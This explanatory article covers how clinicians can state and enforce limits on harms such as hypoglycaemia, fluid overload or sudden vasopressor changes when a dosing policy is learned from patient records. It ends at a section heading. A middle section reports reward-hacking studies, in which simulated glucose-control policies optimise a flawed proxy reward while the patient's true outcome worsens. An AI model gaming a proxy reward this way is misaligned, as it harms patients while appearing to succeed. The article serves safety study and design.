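# How clinicians can specify the outcomes a learned dosing policy must avoid

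## Learned dosing policies and the harms clinicians worry about

A dosing policy is a rule that turns the available information about a patient into a dose of a drug. A simple policy might set a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight and halve the dose if the kidneys are failing. A learned dosing policy is one that a computer program produces by fitting it to records of past treatment. Researchers have fitted such policies for insulin, for sedation, and for the fluids and blood-pressure drugs that intensive care units give in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These policies are appealing because a program can draw on the records of thousands of patients at once, but a policy can score well on those records and still harm patients. Clinicians therefore need a way to specify the outcomes a policy must avoid and to check the policy against that specification before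 any patient gets a dose from it.

### A dose of insulin before a meal

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Clinicians generally want blood glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the target range in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a review of automated pumps by Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026). Glucose above that range is called hyperglycaemia, and glucose below it is called hypoglycaemia. Clinicians take a reading under 54 mg/dL more seriously than one just under 70.

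A meal raises glucose, so people who use insulin take a dose beforehand. Many work out its size with a calculator in an app or a pump. One person's calculator might give 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate in the meal, plus 1 unit for every 50 mg/dL by which glucose exceeds 120. For a 60-gram lunch at a glucose of 170, that comes to 6 + 1 = 7 units. This calculator is a policy, and because it is in use before any learning starts, it is the baseline policy with which any proposed new rule has to be compared. A clinician normally chooses the 10 and the 50, which are the settings a learning program would change.

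Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) used a calculator like this for the medical example in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, with a detailed computer simulation of human metabolism in place of a patient. Their program learned from a set of histories, each the record of one course of treatment. In this example, a history covers a single day and includes the glucose readings, the meals, the doses and what followed. For a hospital patient, it might cover the whole stay.

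The program also needs a score at each step, called the reward, that measures how well things went. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026), for example, is a collection of 376,310 decisions about insulin drips for 12,209 intensive care patients. Its reward depends on the next glucose reading after each decision, and is highest near 112 mg/dL and falls on both sides. The formula gives a reading of 54 about the same score as a reading of 232. Whoever picks this formula makes a medical judgement, knowingly or not, that those two readings are about equally bad for a patient.

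The return is the sum of the rewards over a history. Many methods count later rewards slightly less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

This kind of search is called reinforcement learning. In its ordinary form, the program learns by trial and error. It picks a dose, receives a reward and adjusts, as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes for insulin. Few clinicians would let a program do that to a patient. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed collection of patient histories, without trying doses on anyone.

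Old records can be used, up to a point, to evaluate a dosing rule that nobody has used, because past doses varied. If the new rule would give 8 units where the old one usually gave 7, the records may include days when the person took about 8. One of the learners that Thomas and colleagues tested gives extra weight to recorded days whose doses the candidate policy would have been more likely to choose than the old policy was. It estimates each candidate's return from the weighted days and picks the candidate with the best estimate. Other methods fit a function that predicts the return of every possible dose for a patient in a given condition, and the policy then chooses the dose with the highest predicted return.

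Both approaches become less reliable where there are few records. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a program that learns values from a fixed dataset may greatly overvalue treatments that the data barely support. Suppose the records contain only three lunches with a dose of 12 units, and all three went well by luck. A program that learned by trial and error would soon discover that it had overvalued the dose, but only by harming the patient. An offline learner can't test the dose, so the mistake may remain in the finished policy.

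### Why a safe dose is hard to learn

A dosing policy has to avoid giving too little of a drug as well as too much, so it can't be made safe by giving nothing. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot live without insulin, and a patient in septic shock may die without a drug that would also kill at a higher dose. The policy has to find the safe range between these two harms even as that range changes.

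Drugs take time to act, so the effects of successive doses can overlap. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work about 10 to 15 minutes after it is injected under the skin and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Glucose sensors add another delay because they measure the fluid under the skin, where glucose changes later than it does in the blood. If glucose is still high an hour after lunch, a second dose may look sensible even though most of the first dose's effect is still to come, and together the two can cause low blood glucose in the middle of the afternoon. These delays also make it harder to learn from the records. The lunch dose, the second dose or a brisk walk at two o'clock might have caused the afternoon low, and the learning program has to estimate how much each contributed from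 only a few numbers.

Patients also differ from one another, and the same patient changes from day to day. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of precision dosing, *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, that how fast a body clears a drug changes over time, and that many dosing rules that work for large groups do not reliably fit a single person. A policy with excellent average results may still work poorly for a frail patient whose kidneys clear insulin slowly.

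Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Instead of trying doses on patients, the programs learn from records of doses that clinicians chose. Clinicians treat the sickest patients differently, and the records capture only some of their reasons. Frost and Harris give visual cues at the bedside as an example of what is missing. A nurse may lower a patient's insulin because the patient is pale and sweating, but the database records only the change in dose. In sepsis, clinicians give high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure to patients who are already close to death. A program that doesn't account for how sick these patients were could attribute their deaths to the drugs and recommend withholding them from those who need them most.

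Those difficulties partly explain why, in late 2026, commercial automated insulin pumps run mainly on conventional control algorithms, while dosing policies produced by reinforcement learning are mostly still in research. The pumps are an established treatment for type 1 diabetes. Galeano and colleagues list Control-IQ, Omnipod 5, CamAPS FX and DBLG1 as users of model predictive control, in which the software forecasts glucose from a mathematical model and picks the insulin delivery that should keep the forecast near its target. They list MiniMed 780G under proportional-integral-derivative control, which responds to the current gap between glucose and target, the gap accumulated so far and the speed of change. Some products adapt to their user. CamAPS FX recalculates insulin sensitivity during use, according to *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, whereas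 Control-IQ relies on preprogrammed settings and has no adaptive learning, according to *Closed-loop therapy*. Galeano and colleagues also call the iLet Bionic Pancreas's algorithm adaptive. A controller can adjust its settings to one person without reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the policy with the highest return. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes one policy found by such a search, GLUCOSE, which doses insulin for patients recovering from heart surgery. It learned offline from 5,228 patients, and the evidence for it consists of estimated returns and comparisons with clinicians' dosing. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a trial of another, a reinforcement-learning adviser for fatty meals and exercise, in 15 adults with no comparison group. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced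 fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, attribute the delay in clinical use to problems including safety and training efficiency.

### Harms of insulin, sepsis drugs and sedatives

With insulin, clinicians fear hypoglycaemia most because it develops quickly. The brain needs glucose, and Thomas and colleagues list altered mental status, confusion, coma and death among the consequences of a severe low. Hyperglycaemia usually does harm more slowly, damaging the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, though a serious shortage of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so. A policy can cause few lows simply by letting glucose run high, and a clinician who names only hypoglycaemia as a harm has not ruled that out.

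In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. If a patient gets too little of either, the kidneys and other organs begin to fail. Too much fluid collects in the lungs and tissues and makes breathing harder. Too much vasopressor can deprive the fingers, toes or gut of blood, and some of these drugs disturb the heart's rhythm. The two treatments interact, since a patient who has had enough fluid may need less vasopressor. Limiting only one of them can lead a learned policy to give more of the other.

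Sedatives and strong painkillers can slow or stop breathing and lower blood pressure, and deep sedation tends to keep patients on a ventilator for longer. Too low a dose leaves people in pain or so agitated that they pull out their tubes. Some harm may also appear much later. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to train and test two policies. One policy's reward was based only on pain, while the other's also included a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge. Both policies were associated with lower pain. But patients died more often when clinicians' actual doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and less often when they were closer to the other policy (−0.316). The first correlation is small, and correlations in old records cannot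 show that either policy would cause or prevent deaths. The two policies also differed most in how they treated patients with many other illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. Still, an hourly pain score cannot capture a death three weeks after discharge.

### The designer, the clinician and the patient

The designer of a learning method is usually a statistician or computer scientist, who may never meet a patient and need not know which drug the method will dose. The clinician knows the drug and states what must not happen. In Thomas and colleagues' terms, the clinician is the user. They object that standard machine learning leaves the user to work out how to build a prohibition into the mathematics, which takes knowledge of the data that even a machine learning expert may lack. They propose a class of learning methods, Seldonian algorithms, that shifts this work to the designer.

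The clinician still has to think of the harm and be able to recognise it in a history, which nobody else can do for her. She does not have to predict how often each possible policy would cause it. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

The results of a dosing policy depend partly on what the patient does. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial insulin systems still depend on the wearer to announce meals, and that people often misjudge the carbohydrate or forget to enter it. Seven units is a reasonable dose for a 60-gram lunch, but if the lunch was only 30 grams, the same dose is 3 units too large by the calculator's arithmetic. Patients also live with the results, and may rank the harms differently from their doctors. Someone who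 lives alone, or drives for a living, may gladly accept more high readings in exchange for fewer lows. Zhao asks that studies document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken. A clinician who specifies a harm is answering those questions on the patient's behalf, and would do well to ask the patient first.

### What "rule out" can mean

A clinician who asks for a policy that rules out severe lows could mean at least three different things. Suppose a patient's glucose drops below 54 mg/dL on 4 of every 100 days under the current calculator.

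A clinician who says a policy must avoid an outcome might mean that it must never happen. Software can guarantee this for the dose itself, for example by capping each dose at 10 units. But no dosing rule can guarantee it for blood glucose, because the patient may inject for a meal and then miss it, or run for a bus.

She might mean that the harm should be rare, with a set limit such as a drop below 54 on no more than 1 day in 100. Someone has to defend that number, and it matters whose days are counted. An average of 1 day in 100 across a clinic could mean that most patients have no severe lows while a few have them every week. Zhao cautions that limits on expected harm may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe.

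She might instead mean that severe lows should happen no more often than they do now. The limit is then the patient's current rate of 4 days in 100. This version is easier to settle on because nobody has to agree on an acceptable rate, but it accepts whatever harm the baseline policy already does. Thomas and colleagues use it in their insulin example and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learning method does not return a policy that increases the harm.

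Setting that probability, δ (delta), at 0.05 means that if the learning were repeated many times, each time with fresh histories, at most 5 runs in 100 would return a policy with more lows than the present calculator. It does not mean that the patient will have a low on 5 days in 100. The ceiling of 1 day in 100 needs a δ as well, because any program that learns from a limited number of histories may get unrepresentative ones. A complete request therefore states how much harm the policy may do and how sure the clinician wants to be that it does no more. For this patient, it might read: "glucose below 54 mg/dL on no more days than under the present calculator, with at most a 5% chance that the learning method returns a policy that breaks this limit."

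## Why a penalty in the reward does not rule out a harm

A clinician may request, for example, that a new policy cause no more days below 54 mg/dL than the present calculator does, but standard learning programs have no input for such a request. In the approach that Thomas and colleagues describe as standard, the designer chooses a feasible set, which contains every policy the program may consider, and an objective, which is the number the program should maximise. The program then searches the set for the policy with the highest objective value. To avoid an outcome the clinician fears, the designer can either lower the objective value of policies that cause it or leave those policies out of the set.

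For the mealtime calculator, the feasible set Θ might hold every pair of settings θ (theta) with 5 to 20 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin and 20 to 100 mg/dL of excess glucose per unit. The objective f might be the expected return. The program searches Θ for the θ with the largest f(θ), but it can only estimate f(θ) from past histories.

### How large the penalty has to be

To lower the score of harmful policies, the designer can replace the objective with

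return − λ × harm

where λ (lambda) sets how many points of return one unit of harm costs. This is a soft constraint. It discourages the harm without forbidding it, so a policy that does more harm can still win if its return is high enough.

Suppose the program is choosing among four hypothetical policies for one patient. The return is the percentage of time the patient spends in the target range, and the harm is the number of days in 100 with a severe low.

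| Policy | Time in range (%) | Low days per 100 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present calculator | 68 | 4 | 66 | 60 | 28 |
| Strong doses | 75 | 8 | 71 | 59 | −5 |
| Moderate doses | 70 | 3 | 68.5 | 64 | 40 |
| Weak doses | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With λ at 0.5, the strong doses score highest, and the patient has twice as many lows as before. With λ at 10, the weak doses score highest, and she has no lows but spends half her time out of range, mostly with high glucose. The moderate doses score highest only if λ is between 1 and about 6.7.

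That range depends on the figures in the second and third columns, which nobody has before learning starts, and it changes from patient to patient. If the strong doses kept a second patient in range 83% of the time, with everything else the same, they would score 67 at λ = 2 and beat the moderate doses. The policy would then choose the strong doses and double the second patient's lows, under the same penalty that protected the first patient.

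This is why Thomas and colleagues say that a soft constraint takes extensive domain knowledge or additional data analysis to balance. For the analysis, the designer might train policies with λ at 0.5, 1, 2 and so on, estimate how often each would cause a low, and keep the smallest λ that brings the estimate down to the present rate. Each estimate needs histories. An estimate from the histories used to pick λ would be too favourable to the resulting policy, so the designer needs fresh histories to check it. A person with two months of records may not have enough for both.

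### A published reward for glucose after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* gives the full reward formula for GLUCOSE, an insulin policy for patients recovering from heart surgery, so readers can calculate its trade-offs. The reward for each hour is +0.2 if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL, and −1 if it is below 70 or is 220 or higher. Between these ranges, the reward rises linearly from −1 at 70 to +0.2 at 140, and falls linearly from +0.2 at 180 to −1 at 220. The formula then subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose to discourage large corrections. A dose of 10 units, the most the policy can give in an hour, therefore lowers the reward by 0.1.

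A glucose reading of 40 mg/dL therefore receives the same penalty as a reading of 220. It also receives the same penalty as a reading of 69, so the penalty does not increase as glucose falls further below 70.

Rewards from good hours can also offset the penalties for bad ones. If we add up the rewards and ignore the small penalty for doses, five readings between 140 and 180 add 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, which cancels one reading below 70. A patient with 20 such hours and 4 hours below 70 scores 0 for the day. Another patient who stays at 128 all day scores just under 0, because 128 falls in the band where the reward is still rising. The day with four hours of hypoglycaemia therefore scores very slightly higher.

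The designers, however, set a discount γ of 0.67 per hour instead of using a plain sum, which concentrates the score on roughly the next three hours. They did so because glucose changes quickly, and a policy that weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as near ones may respond too little to the patient's present state. A low in the current hour subtracts 1 point, and even an endless run of good readings afterwards would add back only about 0.41. But a low five hours from now subtracts only 0.67⁵, or about 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 points that a single good reading adds now.

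This reward does penalize falling glucose long before it becomes dangerously low. A reading of 100 scores about −0.49, so the reward favors keeping patients near 140 to 180, far above the level where harm begins. That margin may prevent more lows than a steeper penalty below 70 would.

GLUCOSE also did better than the clinicians in the tests. In 920 test patients from the hospital whose records had trained it, its estimated return was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. In 649 patients from a separate database covering many hospitals, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02. Two endocrinologists, who could see how each case had turned out, wrote down the doses they would have given to 20 patients. GLUCOSE's hourly doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units for patients from the first hospital and 1.90 for the others. The treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97 and 2.24 units.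 Two intensive care specialists, who did not know who had written each dosing plan, rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as safe as those of the eight clinicians in the comparison. When glucose was below 180, GLUCOSE on average recommended less insulin than patients had received.

The 0.0 probably overstates how well GLUCOSE would do, because the team trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on those same 920 patients. The figures from the second database are a fairer test. Even there, a better return doesn't necessarily mean fewer lows, because the same improvement could come from fewer highs or from moving readings of 100 up to 150. Nothing in the study suggests that GLUCOSE would cause more hypoglycaemia than clinicians do, but the reward doesn't rule it out. GLUCOSE's designers ask for a silent trial run and then randomised trials before anyone relies on it.

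### When the learner misjudges its own score

Even with the right λ, the learner can return a bad policy, because it picks the one with the best estimated score, and the estimates are partly luck. Suppose there are 50 candidate policies, all 5 points worse than the baseline, and the records are so limited that each estimate is typically off by about 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 estimates will be about 9 points too high, so that policy will appear 4 points better than the baseline when it is 5 points worse. In practice, similar policies tend to have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the chosen policy's estimate still tends to be too high.

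Even when the penalty is well chosen and the reward matches the clinician's values perfectly, the learner can return a policy that scores worse than the baseline on that reward. In Thomas and colleagues' simulated bolus calculator, a learner with a penalty for low blood sugar sometimes returned policies that caused more lows and scored worse than the original calculator.

Rare harms make the problem worse. If a policy causes a severe low on 4 days in 100, there is about a 9% chance that 60 days of its use will contain none. The estimated harm is then zero, so the penalty is zero however large λ is. A larger λ also amplifies chance variation in the counts. One extra low in 60 days raises the estimated rate by 1.7 per 100, which changes the score by about 3 points when λ is 2 and about 17 when λ is 10. A designer who raises the penalty to be safe may end up with a program that chooses among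 policies mainly by chance differences in their counts.

### Why the dangerous policies can't simply be left out

The other option is to shrink the feasible set until it contains only safe policies, but this requires knowing which policies are safe. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language web page by the group behind the bolus experiment, points out that a medical researcher who can recognise a low in a glucose trace still can't know which calculator settings would make lows more frequent for a particular person, because she doesn't know that person's metabolism in full detail.

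Suppose the designer removes every setting stronger than 1 unit for 8 grams of carbohydrate. One patient may have frequent lows at 1 unit for 10 grams, which is still in the set, while another may need 1 unit for 6 grams, which was removed. The calculator's two settings also interact, since a strong mealtime dose may be fine with a weak correction for high glucose but dangerous with a strong one. The designer could in principle define the set as "all settings that cause no more lows than the present ones". But to apply that definition, he would need to know how the patient's glucose responds to each setting, and Thomas and colleagues note that such knowledge is often not available.

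In larger policies, nobody could work out by hand which weight values would give a patient hypoglycaemia. GLUCOSE is a neural network with three hidden layers of 512 units, so it has more than half a million adjustable weights between those layers alone. A clinician can restrict the dose, as the GLUCOSE team did with its 10-unit maximum. Such rules are useful, but a permitted dose can still cause hypoglycaemia if the patient misses the meal.

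### Flawed rewards in simulated glucose control

In the examples so far, the reward included a penalty for the harm. Designers can also leave something out of the reward or measure it badly, and several groups have deliberately built flawed rewards to study the effects. They call the reward that the program maximises the proxy reward, and what the designer wants the true reward. In a simulation, the researchers can calculate both.

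In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic, a pandemic, a video game and glucose control. Some rewards included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, as a dosing reward would if its penalty for low glucose were too small. Others substituted a different quantity for the intended one, as a designer might use average glucose to represent safety. Another covered only part of the system, as a dosing reward would if it counted low glucose only during the day. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

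Glucose control was one of the five, though its decline was gradual. The program used four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses from a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to choose a new dose every five minutes. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from the patient's glucose levels. The true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit after severe hypoglycaemia and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia further, but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, so the larger networks must have used more than that in extra insulin for each visit they prevented. The harm in this experiment was to the patient's finances, even though the risk of hypoglycaemia fell.

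*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the setup of the same task. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. A higher proxy reward still went along with a higher true reward in the situations that arose under the base policy, which was an ordinary dosing policy. A designer who checked the proxy against existing records would have found that it tracked patients' health.

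The proxy was no longer linked to the true reward once the program optimised the proxy. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was made | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no learning | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for doses unlike the base policy's | −74.8 |
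| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for glucose levels and doses unlike the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy made the patient's health score about eight times as bad as doing nothing. The third row is relevant to anyone who plans to keep a new policy safe by keeping its doses close to the old ones. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the learned policy usually gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the small differences added up and pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels as well as unusual doses worked much better.

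That last method has its own λ, which sets how heavily it penalizes departures from the base policy. The theory gives a value for λ that depends on how closely the proxy and the true reward agree, which nobody knows outside a simulation. The researchers tried a range of values and reported the best result for each method, judged by the true reward, but a hospital could not choose λ that way.

A designer who monitors only the proxy reward during training can also mistake a failing policy for an improving one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a pattern in which the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy continues to rise.

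### How far careful reward design can go

An engineer might fairly reply that all this is an argument for writing better rewards, and some simulations support that. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the true reward cut the base policy's losses by about 40%. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards caused no drop in the true reward as the networks grew, including three of the four that had the right terms but the wrong weights. So a penalty of roughly the right size is sometimes good enough, although one of those three, in the video game, began to lower the true reward with longer training.

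In insulin dosing, *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) reports that penalising low glucose more heavily than high glucose consistently reduced time below range, with little effect on time in range. The evidence is weak because the study used data from 12 people, tested the policy in simulation and trained it for only 10 rounds, and the paper acknowledges that training had not fully converged. Its reward also differs sharply from the heart surgery reward, though both designs are sensible. A simulated reading of 80 mg/dL earned the maximum of 10 points, whereas the heart surgery reward would give the same reading −0.83, close to its worst score. The patients and their targets differ, but a policy trained on the diabetes reward has much less incentive to keep glucose well above 70 mg/dL.

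Designers usually arrive at a good reward by training a policy, seeing what it does wrong, editing the reward and training again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suspect that this is slow and takes expertise in reinforcement learning that many specialists in other fields lack. They instead show a person pairs of histories, one from the newly trained policy and one from a trusted reference policy, and ask which is better. The program then learns a correction to the reward, mostly by lowering the score of behaviour the person disliked. On the test problems that Pan and colleagues devised, this method matched or beat the others they tried and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

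This idea is attractive to clinicians because they only have to recognise a bad day. However, the judgements in the experiments came from a mathematical model of human preferences, not from people. The method also needs histories produced by the flawed policy, so that someone can object to them. A simulator can produce these without harming anyone, but real patients would have to receive the flawed policy's doses first.

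Trial and error has the same weakness, because the designer has to see what a policy does before correcting its reward. Success in simulation shows that one reward worked for those simulated patients. It doesn't give the clinician a figure like δ for the chance that the next run, on a different patient's records, will return a policy that causes more lows than before. Even if the reward has exactly the right weights, a policy that causes more lows can still have the highest total if it earns enough elsewhere.

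A clinician can set a limit more easily than a penalty, though Laidlaw and colleagues are not convinced that explicit limits are the answer either. In their view, limits only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying a set of constraints and weights. They are right that somebody still has to do the specifying, but a limit doesn't require the clinician to say, as a penalty does, how many hours of good glucose make up for an hour at 40 mg/dL. That question may have no sensible answer. For a limit, she has to say what counts as a low and how many are too many, and she can base the second on the number her patient has now.

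## Writing a clinical harm as a measure with a limit

To set a limit on a harm, a clinician has to make five decisions, usually with help from colleagues and an engineer:

1. List the ways the treatment could hurt the patient.
2. For each one, decide what in a history would show it, such as a glucose reading or a dose.
3. Turn that evidence into a number, the harm measure, which is larger when things are worse.
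4. Choose what the number may not exceed.
5. Choose δ, the largest acceptable probability that the learning method returns a policy that breaks the limit.

The first three require more medical than statistical knowledge. Mistakes in them are also the hardest to catch, because every later check of the policy uses the same measure.

### Listing the hazards of sepsis treatment

Two safety analyses of sepsis policies show how clinicians can list the outcomes a policy must avoid. One concerns the AI Clinician, a policy that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the policy sorts the patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each drug. Its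 original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked for doses that this reward might fail to discourage. Experts don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore where treatment becomes dangerous. The team therefore started with underdosing and overdosing of each of the two drugs. Expert clinicians then refined the scenarios over several rounds. The table gives the final four, with counts from 984,269 recorded treatment decisions. Pressures are in mm Hg. Arterial pressure is the average over a heartbeat, and venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

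| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | Decisions for patients in this condition | Clinicians gave the unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
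| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres already retained | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies a more systematic method to a different sepsis policy. The method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers take each flow through a plant and ask what would happen if it went wrong in a standard set of ways. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers did the same for vasopressor delivery, asking what would happen if someone omitted the drug or gave it unintentionally, late or incorrectly. They left out "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

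The team found six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary vasopressor, the wrong vasopressor, a wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between one dose and the next. A list built from "too much" and "too little" would not include sudden changes, because each dose may look reasonable for the patient's condition at that moment. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can cause very high pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.

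They also identified 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation because it came from a computer. A limit on the learned policy can address only some of these. The rest need pump alarms, training and checks by a second person, so it helps to sort the causes before writing a formula.

### From a hazard to a count

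For each scenario, Festor and colleagues counted the decisions in which the patient met the condition and the dose met the definition. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians in three scenarios. In the scenario with too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

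The team then retrained the policy with a reward that subtracted 30 points for every unsafe decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Over all the records, clinicians had made at least one of the four unsafe choices 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times. The retrained policy's total is 12% lower than the clinicians' but only about 6% lower than the original policy's. The estimated return fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, partly because the penalties themselves lower it.

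The penalty reduced the number of unsafe decisions, but 18,929 decisions that experts had labelled unsafe remained. Nobody can say whether the reduction is enough, because the team had not set a target beforehand. At least on these counts, both versions of the policy would meet a limit of "no more unsafe decisions than clinicians make", and both would fail a limit of half as many.

Jia and colleagues did write down a requirement. It said that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They counted a patient as affected if the vasopressor dose ever changed by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one step to the next. To reduce these changes, they gave the program an extra input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty to the function that it minimises in training:

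λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess. Among 2,160 test patients, large jumps affected 3% under the clinicians' actual doses, 35% under the original policy and 8% under the modified one.

Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. The improvement is large, but 170 patients had a large jump under the modified policy, nearly three times the 60 under the clinicians. Readers could disagree about whether 8% is "close to" 3%, so a limit needs a number, or at least a plain comparison such as "no higher than".

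The program chooses among five vasopressor levels with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between zero and the top level exceeds the 0.75 cut-off. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 falls short by 0.004 and counts as safe, though few clinicians would see any difference between that and a jump from 0 to 0.786. Clinicians could quickly find this problem by checking the cut-off against the doses the policy can give.

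*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the same work, reports that clinicians gave vasopressors 15% of the time, while the original policy recommended them 38% of the time and the modified policy 24%. The later hazard list includes unnecessary vasopressors, but the requirement covered only the jumps. The modified policy might be giving the drug to people who don't need it or treating people whom clinicians neglected, and counting the jumps doesn't show which.

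Both teams measured doses instead of patient outcomes, so an analyst can run a new policy over the recorded patient conditions and count its unsafe doses without estimating how patients would have responded. The count only approximates how many unsafe doses the policy would give in practice, because the recorded conditions arose under the clinicians' doses, and patients treated by the new policy would end up in different conditions.

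A dose can also be good care even when the definition classes it as unsafe. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working fairly well, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, for whom doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose, and dying patients, some of whom probably remained in the study even though the team tried to exclude them. A clinician can write such exceptions into the condition if the records identify those patients. Otherwise, a strict limit may push the policy away from treatment that some of them need.

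### Naming a harm that comes later

Some harms don't appear in the dose or in the next few hours. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two sedation policies, one on pain alone and the other on both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both were designed to favour doses close to those clinicians had given, and on average they stayed close. But as the number and severity of a patient's other illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids than clinicians had given and less propofol, a sedative. The policy that also counted deaths did the reverse. For one very ill patient, it tended to recommend lower opioid doses, in line with guidelines for frail patients.

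Neither program had access to diagnoses, so each must have learned to recognise frail patients from vital signs, laboratory results and past doses. The pain-only program, whose goal did not account for deaths, used that information to give more opioids to these patients, who are more vulnerable to the side effects. Old records aren't enough to determine which dosing pattern is safer, but specifying a late harm clearly changed how the policy treated the sickest patients.

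Naming the harm still leaves the question of how to count it. The second policy minimised

average pain + 10 × death

where average pain runs from 0 to 1, and death is 0 or 1. The designers chose the 10 so that a death would outweigh any possible improvement in pain. That is true of a certain death, but doses change the risk of death, usually by a little. On this formula, one extra death in every 100 patients adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the policy would accept it in exchange for lowering everyone's average pain by slightly more than a tenth of the scale. Few clinicians would agree to that if someone put it to them directly. With a limit, they could keep pain as the thing to minimise and require that deaths within 30 days be no more frequent than under current care. That is harder to check than it sounds, since most of what decides whether these patients survive has nothing to do with sedation.

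### Three ways to score low glucose

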